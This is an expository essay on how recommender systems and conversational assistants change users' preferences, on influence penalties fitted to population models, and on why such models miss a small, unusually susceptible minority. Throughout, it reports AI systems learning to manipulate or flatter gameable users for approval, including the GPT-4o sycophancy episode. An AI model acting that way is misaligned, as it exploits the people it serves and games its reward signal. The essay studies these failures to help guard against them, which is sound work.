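# Models of the average user's preference change and the manipulation of unusually susceptible people

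## What preference dynamics are and why a system would try to change them

Preference dynamics are the way a person's preferences change over time in response to what the person sees and does. Conversational assistants influence these changes, as do recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that a user sees. To guard against unwanted changes, researchers have proposed fitting a model to data from many users, using it to predict how a system would change their preferences, and penalising the system in training for changes outside a range judged safe. However, people differ in how readily they respond to influence, so a model that is right about the average user can be wrong about a small minority.

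Suppose an assistant advises a thousand people who have given up drinking and are now thinking of having a drink. Each person rates the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer trains the assistant to collect as many thumbs-up as it can. Of the thousand, 980 approve when the assistant discourages them from drinking and disapprove when it encourages them. The other twenty approve of whatever the assistant encourages, including the drink, but only ten of them approve when it discourages them. An assistant that discourages everyone therefore collects 990 thumbs-up, and one that encourages everyone collects 20. An assistant that can identify the twenty and encourages only them collects all 1,000. This gain of about one per cent comes entirely from giving those twenty people bad advice.

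The figures in the example are made up, but in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behaviour in language models, using simulations where only 2% of users were susceptible to it. They call such users gameable, meaning that a model can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

### Preferences, policies and rewards

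A person's preferences are whatever makes the person rate or choose one thing over another. Most training methods treat them as fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their formalism a person has, at each moment t, a cognitive state θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a function R_θ that scores the system's actions as a person in that state would score them. A transition function

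T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

gives the probability of the next situation s and the next cognitive state θ, given the present ones and the system's action a. The part of T that governs θ is the person's preference dynamics. The action a stands among the conditions, so what the system does now is one of the causes of what the person will want next.

What such a rule looks like for real people is an empirical matter. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) starts from two observations: people tend to follow the recommendations they receive, even random ones, and psychological models of "hedonic adaptation" have opinions drifting back to a baseline after a temporary change. A toy rule with both features is

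u_{t+1} = u_t + k(x_t − u_t) + b(u_0 − u_t)

where u is a person's liking for some kind of content on a scale from 0 to 1, x is the content shown, u_0 is the baseline, b is the speed of return to it, and k is the strength of the pull toward what the system shows. Someone who starts at a baseline of 0.2 and sees content at 1 moves to 0.24 if k is 0.05, and to 0.6 if k is 0.5. The number k stands for susceptibility: how much a given influence changes one person, compared with what would have happened without it.

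Being susceptible is different from being gameable. A man who already wants to drink and rewards the assistant for agreeing is gameable, though the reply may not change him at all. If the assistant persuades a woman to drink, she is susceptible, but she may still give the reply a thumbs-down the next morning.

These dynamics can be hard to see in conversation because no single reply has to have much effect. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user finds the alternatives harder to consider. They present this as a scenario to investigate and do not claim that it is common. More generally, they argue that a user's next request partly reflects the assistant's earlier replies,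 so a repeated request is poor evidence of a fixed preference.

A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to show or say, based on its information about the user. "Discourage everyone" and "encourage only the twenty" are two policies. A reward is the number that training assigns to behaviour, such as a click, a minute of viewing or a thumbs-up, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for adjusting a policy toward higher reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for the models behind ChatGPT. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely.

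### Why changing the user pays

A system rewarded for a person's clicks or approval can earn more reward by serving that person better, or by changing the person so that they are easier to serve. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said of social media that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximise reward, and that "the state of the world in this case is your brain".

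Some preferences lead to more engagement than others. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives two possible reasons. A platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and a strong taste for one kind of content may bring more engagement than a mild taste for many kinds.

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues illustrates this incentive with a small example. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Bob scores each showing by his preferences at the time, so the first scores −100 and every later one scores +100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), so for any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to convert him. The numbers are stipulated, but a theorem in the same paper covers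 a wider class of cases. Suppose that a person has two possible states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the average long-run reward attainable after the change exceeds the best attainable without it, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon will cause the change.

Making a system look only one step ahead removes slow forms of influence but leaves quick ones. A system cannot learn a ten-step plan if training rewards it for only one step. But it still has an incentive to serve clickbait, which raises engagement at once and reduces the user's trust later. A system with a longer horizon would take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove all incentives to influence users.

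OpenAI met a related problem in a deployed product in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update's training included an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. The updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI believed that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a model more likely to agree with them, but weaker evidence about preference change, because OpenAI's later, longer account gives no figures on whether users came to want different things.

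A system may also have an incentive to change its users' preferences and not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this can happen because the system has too little data or capacity, or because training stops at a policy that is merely good enough. These limits may disappear as a developer improves the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), an early treatment of learning systems that change their own users, warns that a change to the learning algorithm or the training regime can cause a system to start acting on a previously hidden incentive.

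### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is not bad in itself. Carroll and colleagues define a system as influencing a person if the person's evaluations develop differently under its policy than they would have if the system had done nothing. A mathematics tutor does this, and so does an effective therapy chatbot. An assistant that never changed anyone's mind would be useless for many of the things people ask of it.

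How a preference changes matters as well as how much it changes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's own scrutiny. Manipulation, in the working definition used here, is influence on beliefs, preferences or choices that circumvents or weakens the person's capacity to reason about them, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. An assistant that tells a former drinker what one drink is likely to lead to is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it leaves out the risk of relapse because users who hear of it press thumbs-down.

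Under this definition, manipulation is wrong because of how it tries to influence someone, so a reply can be manipulative even if it fails. Some evidence supports separating manipulation from its effects. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting manipulative sentences is therefore a poor way to measure influence.

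Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and notes that a minority doubt any definition will work. If bypassing reason means avoiding deliberation altogether, as subliminal advertising is popularly thought to do, then hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies. A popular fix is to define manipulation as hidden influence, but this excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which are done openly and which most people call manipulative. Carroll and colleagues (2023) still think manipulation probably has to be covert, reasoning that someone who knows of the influence and accepts it is being persuaded. The phrase "or weakens" in the working definition covers guilt trips and similar pressure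 without requiring that they be secret.

Akbulut and colleagues refer to influence that deliberately circumvents reason, but there is no agreed way to measure intent in a trained system. The working definition leaves intent out, so it also covers a harmful reply that a system produces once by chance. The cases that matter most for training are the recurring ones, in which a policy manipulates because manipulation has earned reward.

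### The influence penalty and the models behind it

A developer might try to remove the system's incentive to change users by scoring it against their original preferences. For news feeds, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* suggests rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of the user's actual clicks. This removes the direct gain from changing those opinions, but it holds people to their original preferences. If Bob was a conspiracy theorist when the developer measured his preferences, the system's best policy is to keep him one, and to persuade him again if he starts to have doubts.

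An influence penalty is more flexible. It keeps the ordinary reward and subtracts something for unwanted change, so that training maximises

(expected reward) − λ × D(predicted preferences under the policy, predicted preferences under the baseline)

where D measures how far apart two courses of development are and λ sets how much the distance costs. Carroll and colleagues proposed a penalty of this kind for recommender systems in 2022. With λ at zero the penalty does nothing. At the other extreme, a rule that forbids any departure from the baseline leaves a system with little to do: in most of the examples in the 2024 paper, the only policy that satisfies such a rule and counts as optimal is inaction.

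Both courses of development in the formula are predictions. The first has to come from a model, because the developer wants to know what a policy would do to people before it meets them. The second is what the same people would have come to want without the system's steering, usually called natural preference shift, and nobody can observe it in a person who has used the system. Simulations use random recommendations as a stand-in, but an imperfect one, because people tend to follow random recommendations too. Carroll and colleagues list other candidates, including a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all. Choosing a baseline requires a judgement about which changes are acceptable, since people left to themselves might grow more polarised, as Carroll and colleagues note.

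The predictions also depend on whose dynamics the model describes. A population model is a single model fitted to the pooled data of many users. In the toy rule above, it would estimate one k and apply it to everyone. A more elaborate population model can take a person's history as input and predict different futures for different people, but it still bases those predictions on how similar histories usually continue in the pooled data. A per-user model has parameters estimated for one person, including how strongly that person responds to influence. In the toy rule, each of the thousand people who asked about the drink would have a separate k.

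For 980 of those people, the two kinds of model might agree closely enough that the choice between them hardly matters. How well the other twenty are protected depends on how wrong a population model is about them and whether the system learns to exploit that error during training. If it does, the obvious remedy is to model each person individually, but whether that is feasible and whether those people would accept it are open questions.

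## How a model of the average user misses a susceptible minority

In the 2022 paper that proposed the influence penalty, Carroll and colleagues learned preference dynamics from records of behaviour, whereas earlier simulations used dynamics that researchers wrote by hand. Because the dynamics are learned from records, the method could in principle work on a real platform, but the estimate for any one user depends on how well the records cover people like that user.

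### From recorded choices to a penalty

At each step the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues represent items and preferences as vectors, x and u, and measure engagement by the product u·x, which is high when the item suits the preferences. The platform records the slates and the choices but never observes u. To infer it, they assume a choice model, a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to pick each item:

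P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of x in the slate s) × exp(β u·x)

The number β sets how closely people's choices follow their preferences. When β is zero, they pick at random from the slate, and when it is high, they nearly always pick the item they prefer most.

A small neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model uses that distribution and the next slate to predict the next choice. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choices users made. Because the data don't measure preferences directly, several different distributions can explain the same choices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this but found that it caused no problems in their tests.

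To test a new policy, the developer starts with one user's history, lets the policy choose a slate, samples the user's next choice from the network's prediction, adds both to the history and repeats. Averaging many of these simulated futures gives the user's expected preferences under the new policy. The developer compares them with estimates from two other networks. One estimates the user's initial preferences from later behaviour, and the other estimates how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations, as a stand-in for natural preference shift.

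The distance between the two courses of development is

D = Σ_t E[u_t·x_t − u_t^safe·x_t]

where x_t is the item that the user chose under the policy, u_t is what the user wanted at that moment, and u_t^safe is what the user would have wanted on a course that the designer trusts. If a policy turns someone into an enthusiast for items that would otherwise have bored them, D is large. Carroll and colleagues use two safe courses, initial preferences and natural shift, and subtract a multiple of each distance from engagement. After they collect terms, the recommender maximises

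Σ_t E[u_t·x_t + ν₁ u_0·x_t + ν₂ u_t^natural·x_t]

The system therefore earns reward for choices that suit the person as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become without steering. The experiments weight the three terms equally.

### The results in simulation

Testing the method requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues ran it on simulated users. A preference in their simulation is a direction on a circle. Users start near 130° and mostly drift toward 80° under random recommendations. But they choose more predictably around 270°, so a recommender can get more engagement from anyone it moves there. The dataset had 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, and the researchers used three quarters of them for training.

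The scores below are cumulative, averaged over 1,000 trajectories and measured with the simulated users' true preferences. Some recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. Others trained only against the learned model, as they would have to on a real platform. (The published sums differ slightly from the totals of their parts.)

| Recommender | Engagement | Fit to initial preferences | Fit to natural preferences | Sum |
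|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, trained on simulated users | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised, trained on simulated users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |
| Unpenalised, trained against the learned model | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 |
| Penalised, trained against the learned model | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and raised the sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Training against the learned model did almost as well, at 15.52. This result is more useful, because a developer should not train an unsafe policy on real people. An unpenalised recommender that optimised only one step ahead scored 9.69. It shifted people's preferences less than the long-horizon recommender did, but in the same direction.

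The learned model was less reliable for evaluating policies than for training them. It overestimated the sum for the first policy in the table as 8.91 (the true figure was 6.33) and the sum for the third as 7.17 (the true figure was 3.36). Its estimates for the penalised policies were slightly too low. It still correctly ranked the penalised policies above the unpenalised ones, which Carroll and colleagues emphasise, but its largest errors made the most manipulative policies look better than they were.

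### What the method averages

*Influencing Bandits* (Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir, 2024) studies a recommender that tries to increase the share of people who prefer one option. The paper models the population as an urn of coloured balls. In one version of the model, each recommendation adds one ball, whose colour depends on whether the person liked the recommendation. Every response therefore has the same weight, so this version cannot represent people who are easier to influence than others.

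The network of Carroll and colleagues conditions on each user's history, so it can predict different responses for different users. But it uses the same parameters for all users, and its training loss weights every recorded trajectory equally, so common kinds of user influence the parameters more than rare ones. The prediction for each user is also an average over simulated futures, so if a user's history fits two kinds of person, the prediction mixes the futures of both.

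The baseline also ignores the user's internal state, apart from their estimated initial preferences, and Carroll and colleagues expect this to make it less accurate. It predicts the same natural preference shift for two people with the same estimated initial preferences, even if one of them is far more impressionable.

The published scores are also means over a cohort, and their standard errors, all below 0.1, do not rule out a badly served minority. If 980 trajectories scored 16.38 and the other 20 scored zero, the mean would still be 16.05 and the standard error about 0.07.

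The simulation had no susceptible minority. According to the paper's appendix, every simulated user had the same curve relating β to position on the circle and the same flexibility parameter, 0.9, which governs the trade-off between keeping current preferences and adopting more convenient ones. Users differed in their starting preferences, which had a standard deviation of 20°, and in the random variation in their choices. The experiments therefore show that a network can recover one shared set of dynamics well enough to train a recommender against it, but they provide no evidence about a user whose dynamics differ from everyone else's.

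A population model can fail for unusually susceptible users in three ways. They may be missing from the data, or they may be in the data but have too little weight in the fit. The model may also describe them correctly, but the penalty is then averaged over all users, so this minority has little effect on it.

### When the minority is missing from the data

A platform's data may not identify susceptible people even if they use the platform every day. Suppose that no past policy ever showed gambling advertisements. Someone who would quickly take up gambling then has the same kind of record as anyone else, because the record contains no response to such advertisements. Carroll and colleagues point out that their model has to generalise to histories that only the new policy would produce, and they expect it to do better if the data come from many diverse policies. Half the trajectories in their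 own dataset came from a policy that kept picking a random direction on the circle and concentrating the slate around it. A platform that mostly shows people what they already like collects much less information about how they respond to anything else. Testing the model on held-out data will not reveal this gap, because those data come from the same past policies.

Developers of conversational assistants can use language models to play the users, but these simulated users may not include unusual people. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) measures the ratio of variation within each user's behaviour to variation between users. The ratio is about 0.29 for real people and 0.7 to 0.87 for simulated ones, so the simulated users are much harder to tell apart. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes language models as acting like an "average persona",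 with mean behaviour that may match real people's but too little variation around it. Simulated users also tend to be too cooperative. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer-service agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

These comparisons concern clicks, tone and cooperation, so they are only indirect evidence about susceptibility, but a simulator that blurs ordinary differences between people is unlikely to reproduce a rare one by accident. Researchers are trying to make simulators cover a wider range of user behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap between their behaviour and that of real users. It took first steps toward closing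 the gap by combining simulators with complementary behaviour. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) conditions the simulator on a learned description of each user. That description might capture susceptibility, but only if the user's record contains some sign of it.

A researcher can also set differences in susceptibility by hand in a simulation. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) draws the recommender's influence on each user from a uniform distribution between 0.2 and 0.8. Users therefore vary, but there is no extremely susceptible minority, since nobody can respond more than 1.6 times as strongly as the average user. The simulation assumes this range, but how much real people differ is an empirical question.

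### When the minority counts for too little in the fit

Suppose now that the data include the minority and its responses to the relevant content. In the toy rule introduced earlier, let the pull k be 0.05 for 98% of users and 0.5 for the other 2%. If everyone is about equally far from the content they see, fitting a single k by least squares gives the average:

0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.059

This is nearly right for the majority and more than eight times too low for the minority.

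A flexible network can do better by predicting different responses for different histories, but training does little to make it learn a rare pattern. A 2% minority would supply about 150 of the 7,500 training trajectories that Carroll and colleagues used, or ten in each training batch of 500. The predictions for those ten could be badly wrong without raising the average loss by much. A check that Carroll and colleagues recommend has the same problem. They found that a wrong choice model had a higher error in predicting choices on held-out data, but a choice model that is wrong for only 2% of users would barely change the average error.

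In some cases, a recommender that wrongly treats users as alike also makes their preferences alike. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a recommender that treats preferences as fixed, although its users' preferences move toward whatever it recommends. In one simulation with three users, two had almost identical profiles. When one of the two made only 2% of the visits, the recommender had too little data to tell them apart, and both ended up with similar preferences. When each made 49% of the visits, it gave them different recommendations and their preferences diverged.

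The three users in the example differed in taste but followed the same update rule, so the example isn't direct evidence about susceptibility. But it suggests why more data may not correct an early mistake. By the time the recommender has collected enough observations of the rare user, that user's preferences may have changed to match the mistaken prediction.

### When the penalty averages the minority away

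Even a model that predicts everyone perfectly leaves the developer with the question of how to combine the predictions. The following example is stylised and its numbers are invented. On a scale from 0 to 1, a policy shifts 98% of users by 0.01 more than they would have shifted anyway, and shifts the other 2% by 0.8. The developer accepts any policy whose mean shift is at most 0.05. The mean is

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.0258

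so the policy passes, although each person in the minority has shifted by 16 times the limit. In fact this limit could never protect them. If the policy moved them the whole length of the scale, the mean would still be only 0.0298. The minority would have to make up about 5% of users before a shift of 0.8 brought the mean up to the limit.

If the developer instead squares each shift before taking the mean, the result is 0.0129. This exceeds the corresponding limit of 0.0025 (0.05 squared), so the policy fails. But a minority of about 0.37% could still shift by 0.8 without breaking that limit. Averaging the shifts with their direction included is worse than averaging their sizes or their squares, because opposite shifts cancel. If half the minority moved up by 0.8 and half moved down by 0.8, the mean would be 0.0098.

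The penalised objective of Carroll and colleagues is less vulnerable than a limit on the mean, because it adds up a reward and a penalty for each simulated user. If the policy can treat users differently and the model is right about the minority, manipulating one of them improves the objective only when the engagement gained from that person outweighs the penalty for that person, regardless of the minority's size.

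The size of the minority matters when the policy has to treat everyone alike. For example, suppose a slate adds 0.03 to the objective for each of the 98% and subtracts 1 for each of the susceptible 2%. It raises the average objective by 0.0294 − 0.02 = 0.0094, so training favours it. The size of the minority also matters when a developer compares finished policies by their cohort averages.

Breaking the results down by group can help if the developer knows which groups to look at. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) did this for simulated purchases and found that a recommender's effect on diversity varied substantially across groups of users. In one of its simulations, sales of niche items rose, but mainly because people who had bought them before bought more. Some of the groups were defined by level of engagement, which a platform can get from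 its records. Susceptibility is harder to look up, but a developer could report the largest predicted shifts, or use an objective that gives more weight to the worst-affected users, without defining groups first.

### How much history it takes to tell users apart

A defender of population models can correctly reply that, in principle, a flexible network with enough history would recognise susceptible users, and the developer could then apply the limit to each person separately. The disagreement is about how much data this takes and what the data must contain.

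In the toy rule, one exposure raises the liking for some kind of content from 0.2 to 0.24 in the ordinary user and to 0.6 in the susceptible one. If each then clicks on the next item of this kind with a probability equal to their liking, the susceptible user is 2.5 times as likely to click and about half as likely not to click. If 2% of people are susceptible and likings stay at these levels, the model needs about 21 such observations of a typical susceptible user to assign a 90% probability to that user being susceptible.

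A system that limits each person's expected shift can become cautious much sooner. With the shifts of 0.01 and 0.8 from the earlier example, a user's expected shift exceeds the limit of 0.05 once the probability that the user is susceptible passes about 5%. Two clicks in a row raise that probability to 11%, so the limit would protect some people almost at once. However, only 36% of susceptible users click twice in a row, and about eight in nine of the people who do are ordinary users. The system would therefore be needlessly careful with many people and, at least at first, miss most of those it was meant to protect.

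The calculation assumes that the model has both users' initial preferences. Otherwise, a click may come from someone who already liked the content. The training data must also include enough susceptible people for the model to learn what their histories look like.

Researchers in control theory have studied a version of this problem, in which the data come from several groups with different dynamics and nobody knows who belongs to which. In *Learning Mixtures of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Chen and Poor (2022) gave the first efficient algorithms with guarantees for learning each group's dynamics from short histories. Their systems receive no outside inputs, so the guarantees cover only how groups drift, not how they respond to what someone shows them.

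*Tensor Decompositions Meet Control Theory* (Bakshi, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that also handles inputs. The number of histories it needs grows polynomially in 1/w, where w is the share of the smallest group, and in 1/γ, where γ measures how distinct the groups' responses are. For a 2% minority, 1/w is 50. Each history must also have at least 6(s + 1) steps, where s is the number of steps over which the hidden states and the groups' responses become distinguishable. For the toy rule with two values of k and no return to baseline, s is 2, so the guarantee requires at least 18 steps, whereas the trajectories in the 2022 simulation had ten. The comparison is loose, because those simulated users followed a more complicated rule and shorter histories may sometimes suffice.

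Pooling people who respond alike reduces how much history each must supply. In *Learning Clusters of Partially Observed Linear Dynamical Systems*, Rui and Dahleh (2025) roughly estimate each individual's response, sort individuals into clusters, and then fit a better model to each cluster. Only a few members of a cluster need long histories. The error of the refined estimate falls with the square root of the number of histories in the cluster. If all histories are equally long and informative, the error for a group of 2% is therefore about seven times that for a group of 98%, even if the sorting is perfect. The formal guarantee also assumes that the clusters are well separated and equally large, and a small minority by definition violates the assumption of equal size.

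Rui and Dahleh also warn that similar parameters can produce very different behaviour in the long run. If a person's departure from their baseline shrinks by 2% at each step, about 13% of it remains after 100 steps, whereas if it grows by 2%, it becomes more than seven times as large. A model with a small error in this rate could therefore predict that someone will return to their baseline when their preferences are moving further from it.

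The guarantees of Bakshi and colleagues and of Rui and Dahleh both assume random inputs that do not depend on what the individual did before. A working recommender, however, chooses content based on what people did before. If it shows someone more and more of what they click on, its records may not show whether the recommendations changed the person's behaviour or only responded to it. Randomising the content would distinguish the two, but it would also expose susceptible people to material that might change them.

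Bakshi and colleagues show that their algorithm can recover each group's dynamics and its share of the population even when the groups overlap too much for anyone to sort individual histories into them reliably. A developer in that position would know that about 2% of users are ten times as easy to influence as the rest, without knowing which users they are.

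## How unevenly people are influenced, and whether it can be predicted

The toy rule treats susceptibility as a known number, k. Estimating it for a real person requires a comparison that nobody can make directly. Let Y_i(1) be what person i believes, wants or chooses after some influence, and Y_i(0) what the same person would have believed, wanted or chosen without it. The person's susceptibility to that influence is the difference:

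s_i = Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)

Only one of the two terms can be observed for each person, because a person either has the conversation or doesn't. Experimenters therefore assign people at random to the influence or to a control condition and compare the two groups' averages. This gives a good estimate of the average s_i but shows little about how s_i varies between people.

Suppose that 30% of a control group agree with a statement, compared with 40% of a group that has discussed it with an assistant. The assistant may have persuaded 10% of people and left everyone else's views unchanged. Or it may have persuaded 40% and put off the 30% who would otherwise have agreed. Any share of persuaded people from 10% to 40% fits the same two averages. Ratings on a continuous scale also leave the spread of individual effects uncertain. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 22 points in both groups, the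 standard deviation of the individual effects could in principle be anything from 0 to 44 points.

Researchers therefore use substitutes. Some ask the same person before and after a conversation and treat the first answer as Y_i(0), which counts ordinary inconsistency in the person's answers as influence. Others watch one person make many decisions, which works only if the person responds in much the same way each time.

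### Exposure, vulnerability and gameability

Susceptibility is easy to confuse with exposure, vulnerability to harm, and gameability. Exposure is how much of an influence reaches a person, and vulnerability to harm is how much the person stands to lose if the influence works. As explained earlier, a user is gameable if a system can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

Suppose an assistant uses inflated figures to promote a risky investment fund. Ana is susceptible, because she would move her savings into the fund after one conversation. But she never uses the assistant, could easily afford the loss, and would give a bad rating to anything that sounded like a sales pitch. Ben is exposed, because he sees the pitch every day, but he ignores it, has plenty of money, and is also a harsh rater. Carla lives on her savings and a bad investment would ruin her, but she seldom goes online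 and would neither believe the pitch nor approve of it. Dan is gameable, because he gives a thumbs-up to any reply that praises the fund. But he is well off, rarely asks about the fund, and made up his mind about it years ago, so the praise doesn't lead him to buy more.

A person's expected harm is roughly the product of their exposure, their susceptibility and the loss a given change causes them. Someone at three times the average on each would face 27 times the harm of an average person. Finding that harm is concentrated in a few people therefore doesn't show that they are unusually susceptible, because they may use the product more or have more to lose.

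### A strongly influenced minority behind a moderate average

The best evidence here that an average can conceal a strongly influenced minority comes from judgments of news stories. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, reanalysed an earlier experiment in which groups of 11 people decided one after another whether a story was real or fake. In one condition, participants recorded their own impression, saw an AI system's prediction and the judgments of those before them, and then gave a final answer. Lu and colleagues model that answer as a weighted vote. Apart from a constant, the log-odds of answering "real" are

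β_private s + β_AI c + β_public T

where s is the person's own impression and c the AI prediction (each +1 for real and −1 for fake), and T is the number of earlier "real" judgments minus the number of "fake" ones. The ratio β_AI/β_private determines what happens when the AI contradicts someone and there are no earlier judgments to consider. Below 1, the person usually keeps to the first impression. Above 1, the person usually switches.

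The overall ratio was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67), so the average participant gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression. Lu and colleagues then fitted a mixture model, which allows for several types of people with different weights. By a standard criterion, three types gave the best balance of fit and complexity. About 46% of participants gave much more weight to their own impression than to the AI. About 20% belonged to a type with a ratio of 1 or more, meaning they gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. The model could not clearly place the remaining 34%. A developer who applied the 0.49 ratio to everyone would wrongly expect about a fifth of people to resist the AI when it contradicted them.

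That fifth may not have been gullible. The AI was right about 75% of the time, whereas participants' own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An ideal reasoner who knew both figures would have given one AI prediction the weight of about 18 private impressions:

log(0.75/0.25) / log(0.515/0.485) ≈ 18

By this standard, the people who deferred to the AI came closest to behaving sensibly. Being so ready to defer would hurt them if the AI were usually wrong or had been trained to mislead them.

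The ratio is also an imperfect measure of susceptibility, because it can exceed 1 when someone trusts the AI a great deal or when someone has little faith in their own impression. The data identify only the ratios of the weights, so they cannot distinguish these cases. A three-type model does not prove that there are three types of people, since a mixture model can divide a smooth range of responses into types. A fifth of participants is a much larger group than the 2% in the earlier examples.

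### Trait, passing state or topic

If susceptibility is a stable trait, a developer could in principle measure it once. If it comes and goes with distress or tiredness, somebody has to notice it at the time, and if it depends on the subject, a person who is hard to move on politics may be easy to move on health. One way to set this out is to write the response of person i on topic j at time t as

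s_ijt = a_i + b_ij + c_it + noise

where a_i is the person's general readiness to be influenced, b_ij an adjustment for the topic and c_it an adjustment for the person's state. An experiment that measures each person once, on one topic, observes only the sum.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a questionnaire can detect the general part. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then received advice on five of the questions, mostly by chatting with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first three experiments, they also completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, which measures traits associated with being easily persuaded in other settings.

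Within single experiments, scores on the scale were only weakly and inconsistently related to whether the assistant changed people's answers. Across the three experiments pooled, the assistant's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation on the scale. Most of this came from one part of the scale, need for cognition (a disposition to engage in effortful thinking), and people with less of it were easier to persuade. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject gave more accurate answers to begin with, but were no better at resisting the assistant.

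An effect of 3.9 points is real but of little use for finding the most susceptible people. If scores follow a bell curve and persuasion rises linearly with score, the top 2% of scorers are on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so an assistant would persuade them about nine points more often than the average participant. Even this may be an overestimate, because participants filled in the scale after their conversations, and having just changed their minds could have affected how they described themselves.

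Circumstances made more difference. An assistant had an estimated 82% chance of talking participants out of a correct first answer if they had been 50% confident in it, and a 60% chance if they had been 90% confident. In the third experiment, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48% of the participants who had received no feedback, but only 21% of those who had seen the correct answer after each conversation. The questionnaire would predict a gap that large, 27 points, between two people seven standard deviations apart.

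The layout of a page can also make the same population look more or less susceptible. In the experiment that Lu and colleagues reanalysed, an AI prediction influenced people about as much as 3.5 earlier participants' judgments if they saw it after forming an impression, and about as much as 6.1 if they saw it first.

These results suggest that a person's situation explains much of how easily an assistant can influence them, but do not rule out a stable trait of being easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues held all five conversations in one session, so their data cannot show whether the same people would be easy to persuade a month later. Their questions also had correct answers, and they are unsure whether the findings would hold for politics or ethics, where people's views are often part of their identity.

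### Hidden objectives and the prediction of belief change

A system with an undisclosed aim is closer to the case that matters for training. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three assistants. One tried only to benefit the user, another had a covert aim, and the third had a covert aim and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative assistants shifted people's decisions and preferences, and the one without the tactics could be as effective as the one with them.

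Akbulut and colleagues used a similar comparison on a much larger scale. Their 10,101 participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges, while others turned over information cards about it. Everyone then gave a final view. The cards help separate the effect of conversing with the model from the effect of learning more about the topic.

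Both designs are suited to estimating average effects. With 233 people divided evenly among three assistants, a susceptible 2% would be one or two people per assistant. The larger sample would contain about 200 such people, but each participant gave one rating before the conversation and one after, so the susceptible people would look the same as those who happened to change their minds that day.

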